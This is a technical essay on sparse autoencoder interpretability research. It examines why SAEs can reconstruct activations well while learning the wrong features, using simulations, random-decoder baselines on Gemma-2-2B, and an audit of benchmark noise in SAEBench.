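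By a rough calculation, the encoder should find strongly active neurons easily but miss weak ones. Suppose the output vectors have length 1 and random directions, all eight active neurons have strength 1, and the encoder scores each neuron by its true direction. Active neurons then score about 1, give or take 0.17, and the highest score among the 8,184 inactive ones is about 0.7, so the encoder would nearly always choose correctly. But if one of the eight has a strength of only 0.4, about 70 inactive neurons will typically score higher, and the encoder will miss it. That would leave about 2% of the output's squared length unexplained, compared with the SAE's actual error of 3.6%.

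Such errors could make up much of the SAE's reconstruction error, and a one-layer encoder cannot avoid them entirely (the amortisation gap). They do not directly explain why the decoder's directions are wrong, although the decoder also gets misleading gradients when the encoder picks the wrong latents.

To separate these explanations, researchers could fix the decoder at V_out, train only the encoder, and separately run a stronger search, such as gradient pursuit, on each output. If the search found the right neurons and the trained encoder did not, the one-pass encoder would be the obstacle. If both found them, the problem would be learning the dictionary. If neither did, the output alone might not identify the neurons in practice, and methods that see the layer's input would have a real advantage. Researchers could also compare the trained encoder's error with 0.036. If the error were higher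 even with the true decoder, squared error would favour the wrong dictionary and longer training would not help.

The SAE's error counts as fitting error in all of these cases. But 3.6% is not an estimate of the fitting error on an ordinary model, because one MLP's output is a much easier target than the residual stream. After the third layer, the Sparse Transformer's residual stream contains the token's embedding, three attention outputs and three MLP outputs. Only the MLP outputs have a known sparse code, so the error of an SAE fitted to this residual stream could also include representation mismatch. The ParityTransformer's bottlenecks, with their 48 active latents, would be a harder test with a known code.

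Another way to bring the test closer to ordinary models is to fit an SAE and a transcoder to a dense copy of the sparse layer. This would show whether they can recover a sparse code that a dense layer only approximates. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the middle layer, and it reached a normalised error of 0.078. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, so single neurons no longer had single meanings. One combined body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time.

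### When the wrong features reconstruct better

The main SAE in this test had the right L0, but nobody knows the right value for ordinary models. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) proves that training rewards an SAE for learning wrong directions when its L0 is too low, and demonstrates this in experiments.

A small case shows why. Take two features, A and B, with perpendicular directions and strength 1, and allow only one active latent. Suppose that half the tokens with A also have B. With the true directions, the SAE reconstructs A perfectly when it is alone but misses B when both are present, so its average squared error on these tokens is 0.5. Now tilt A's latent towards B by an angle θ:

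average error = ½ sin²θ + ½ (1 − sin 2θ)

Tilting the latent by a small angle θ raises the error on tokens with A alone in proportion to θ², but lowers the error on tokens with both in proportion to θ, so any small tilt reduces the average error. The average error is lowest, at 0.19, when θ is about 32°. Gradient descent would therefore move the latent away from the true direction even if training started there.

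Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. Some features tended to occur together and others apart, and an average of 11 were active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. When the L0 was 5, every latent mixed several features, and the SAE's mean squared error was 2.73. An SAE with the true dictionary and the same L0 of 5 had an error of 4.88, so anyone choosing between the two by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct one.

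An L0 of 18 also produced some mixed latents, but many remained correct. The SAE still learned the right features when L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when L0 started at 2 and rose to 11. A low L0 was also harmful in the Sparse Transformer results, where allowing only four active latents lowered the SAE's match from 0.464 to 0.378, while allowing 16 did no harm.

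On real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to use indirect evidence. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at a range of L0 values and tested them with sparse probing. Scores peaked at an L0 of around 200, while many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. They also propose the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions as a check that needs no labels. In their simulations this average was lowest at the true L0, because mixed latents share components. On one Gemma layer the minimum was so broad that the check could only rule out values that were clearly too low.

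This complicates any comparison of reconstruction errors at a fixed, low L0. Joint training could in principle help by reducing the number of features the model itself uses per token. But a smaller error at an L0 of 10 would not show that it had, because the jointly trained SAE might only have learned a more efficient mixture.

A stronger search does not solve the problem either. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are correlated, and many form hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only when a more general one is. They gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the models have features.

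One type, the matching pursuit SAE, chooses its latents one at a time, much as gradient pursuit does. It explained the most variance, but its latents matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more by reducing the number of dimensions, this SAE explained even more variance and its features became worse. They interpret this to mean that the search uses accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction. A test of stronger inference on the Sparse Transformer should therefore first hold the decoder fixed at the true one, because otherwise the search could lower the error by learning another wrong dictionary.

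Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, although they reconstructed poorly. They detected individual features with an F1 score of about 0.88. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences detected, and 1 is perfect. Linear classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. Each classifier does the same job as one row of an SAE's encoder followed by a threshold, so a one-pass encoder could in principle have detected nearly all of these features. The Sparse Transformer's layer should be no harder by simple counts, with eight active neurons in 256 dimensions compared with 34 features in 768. However, its learned output vectors may overlap more than the artificial features do.

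Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAEs and their training are at fault, since the features in this data are linear directions. But an SAE with a quarter as many latents as there are features cannot represent every activation exactly, so some error would remain even after perfect training. The Sparse Transformer test avoids this ambiguity because its SAE had a latent for every neuron.

An SAE with the right number of latents can explain most of the variance and still miss almost all the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance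 but recovered almost none of the features. The BatchTopK SAE matched only three with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones. Rare features add little to the average error, so an SAE can miss most of them and still reconstruct well. This may also have happened in the Sparse Transformer, where an average neuron is active on only one token in a thousand. Comparing each neuron's match with how often it is active would show whether it did.

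The two sets of simulations differ in which type of SAE did best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on SynthSAEBench, TopK again recovered features best and Matryoshka did worst. Matryoshka had done best in the benchmark's own tests, but those did not include TopK and used different training settings and measures of recovery. All four types matched the true features better with 100 active latents than with 20, which is further evidence that setting L0 too low does more damage than setting it too high.

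### Random baselines on real activations

Researchers cannot measure feature recovery directly on an ordinary language model, so they rely on indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether those tests can distinguish a trained SAE from one with partly random directions. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. One kept its decoder at random directions, and another did the same with its encoder. The third, which they call soft-frozen, could change each decoder direction only as long as its cosine with the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

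| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The editing test measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated descriptions, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. The Sparse Transformer's neurons scored 0.866 on a similar test, so a high score does not show that a latent is one of the model's own units.

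Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every test. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but falls far behind on editing. The soft-frozen one does the reverse, scoring 0.723 on probing with five latents, compared with 0.849 for the fully trained SAE. In 30 statistical comparisons across two models and three layers, variance explained separated the trained SAEs from the baselines every time, probing 21 times and editing 20 times.

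The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That would be a better match than the SAE achieved on the Sparse Transformer. Good results from this version may therefore reflect features it partly learned. The fully frozen versions are cleaner baselines, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on SAEs. They did not try the baselines on transcoders.

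Noise in the tests is part of the trouble. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, running each test five times on one unchanged SAE, also from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For probing with one latent, two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, but the frozen decoder trailed the fully trained SAE by only 0.029. A newer version of the probing test, with 113 datasets instead of five, reduced the threshold to 0.004.

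Two other tests in SAEBench delete the latents most closely linked to a concept and check whether classifiers for that concept change as they should. At some settings, SAEs scored lower on both tests the longer they had trained. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using these tests to evaluate SAEs.

He also trained four similar types of Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Of 34 measures, only seven distinguished the types with confidence, and four of those measure reconstruction. So reconstruction error is the most precise measure researchers have for ordinary models, even though an SAE can lower it by learning the wrong features.
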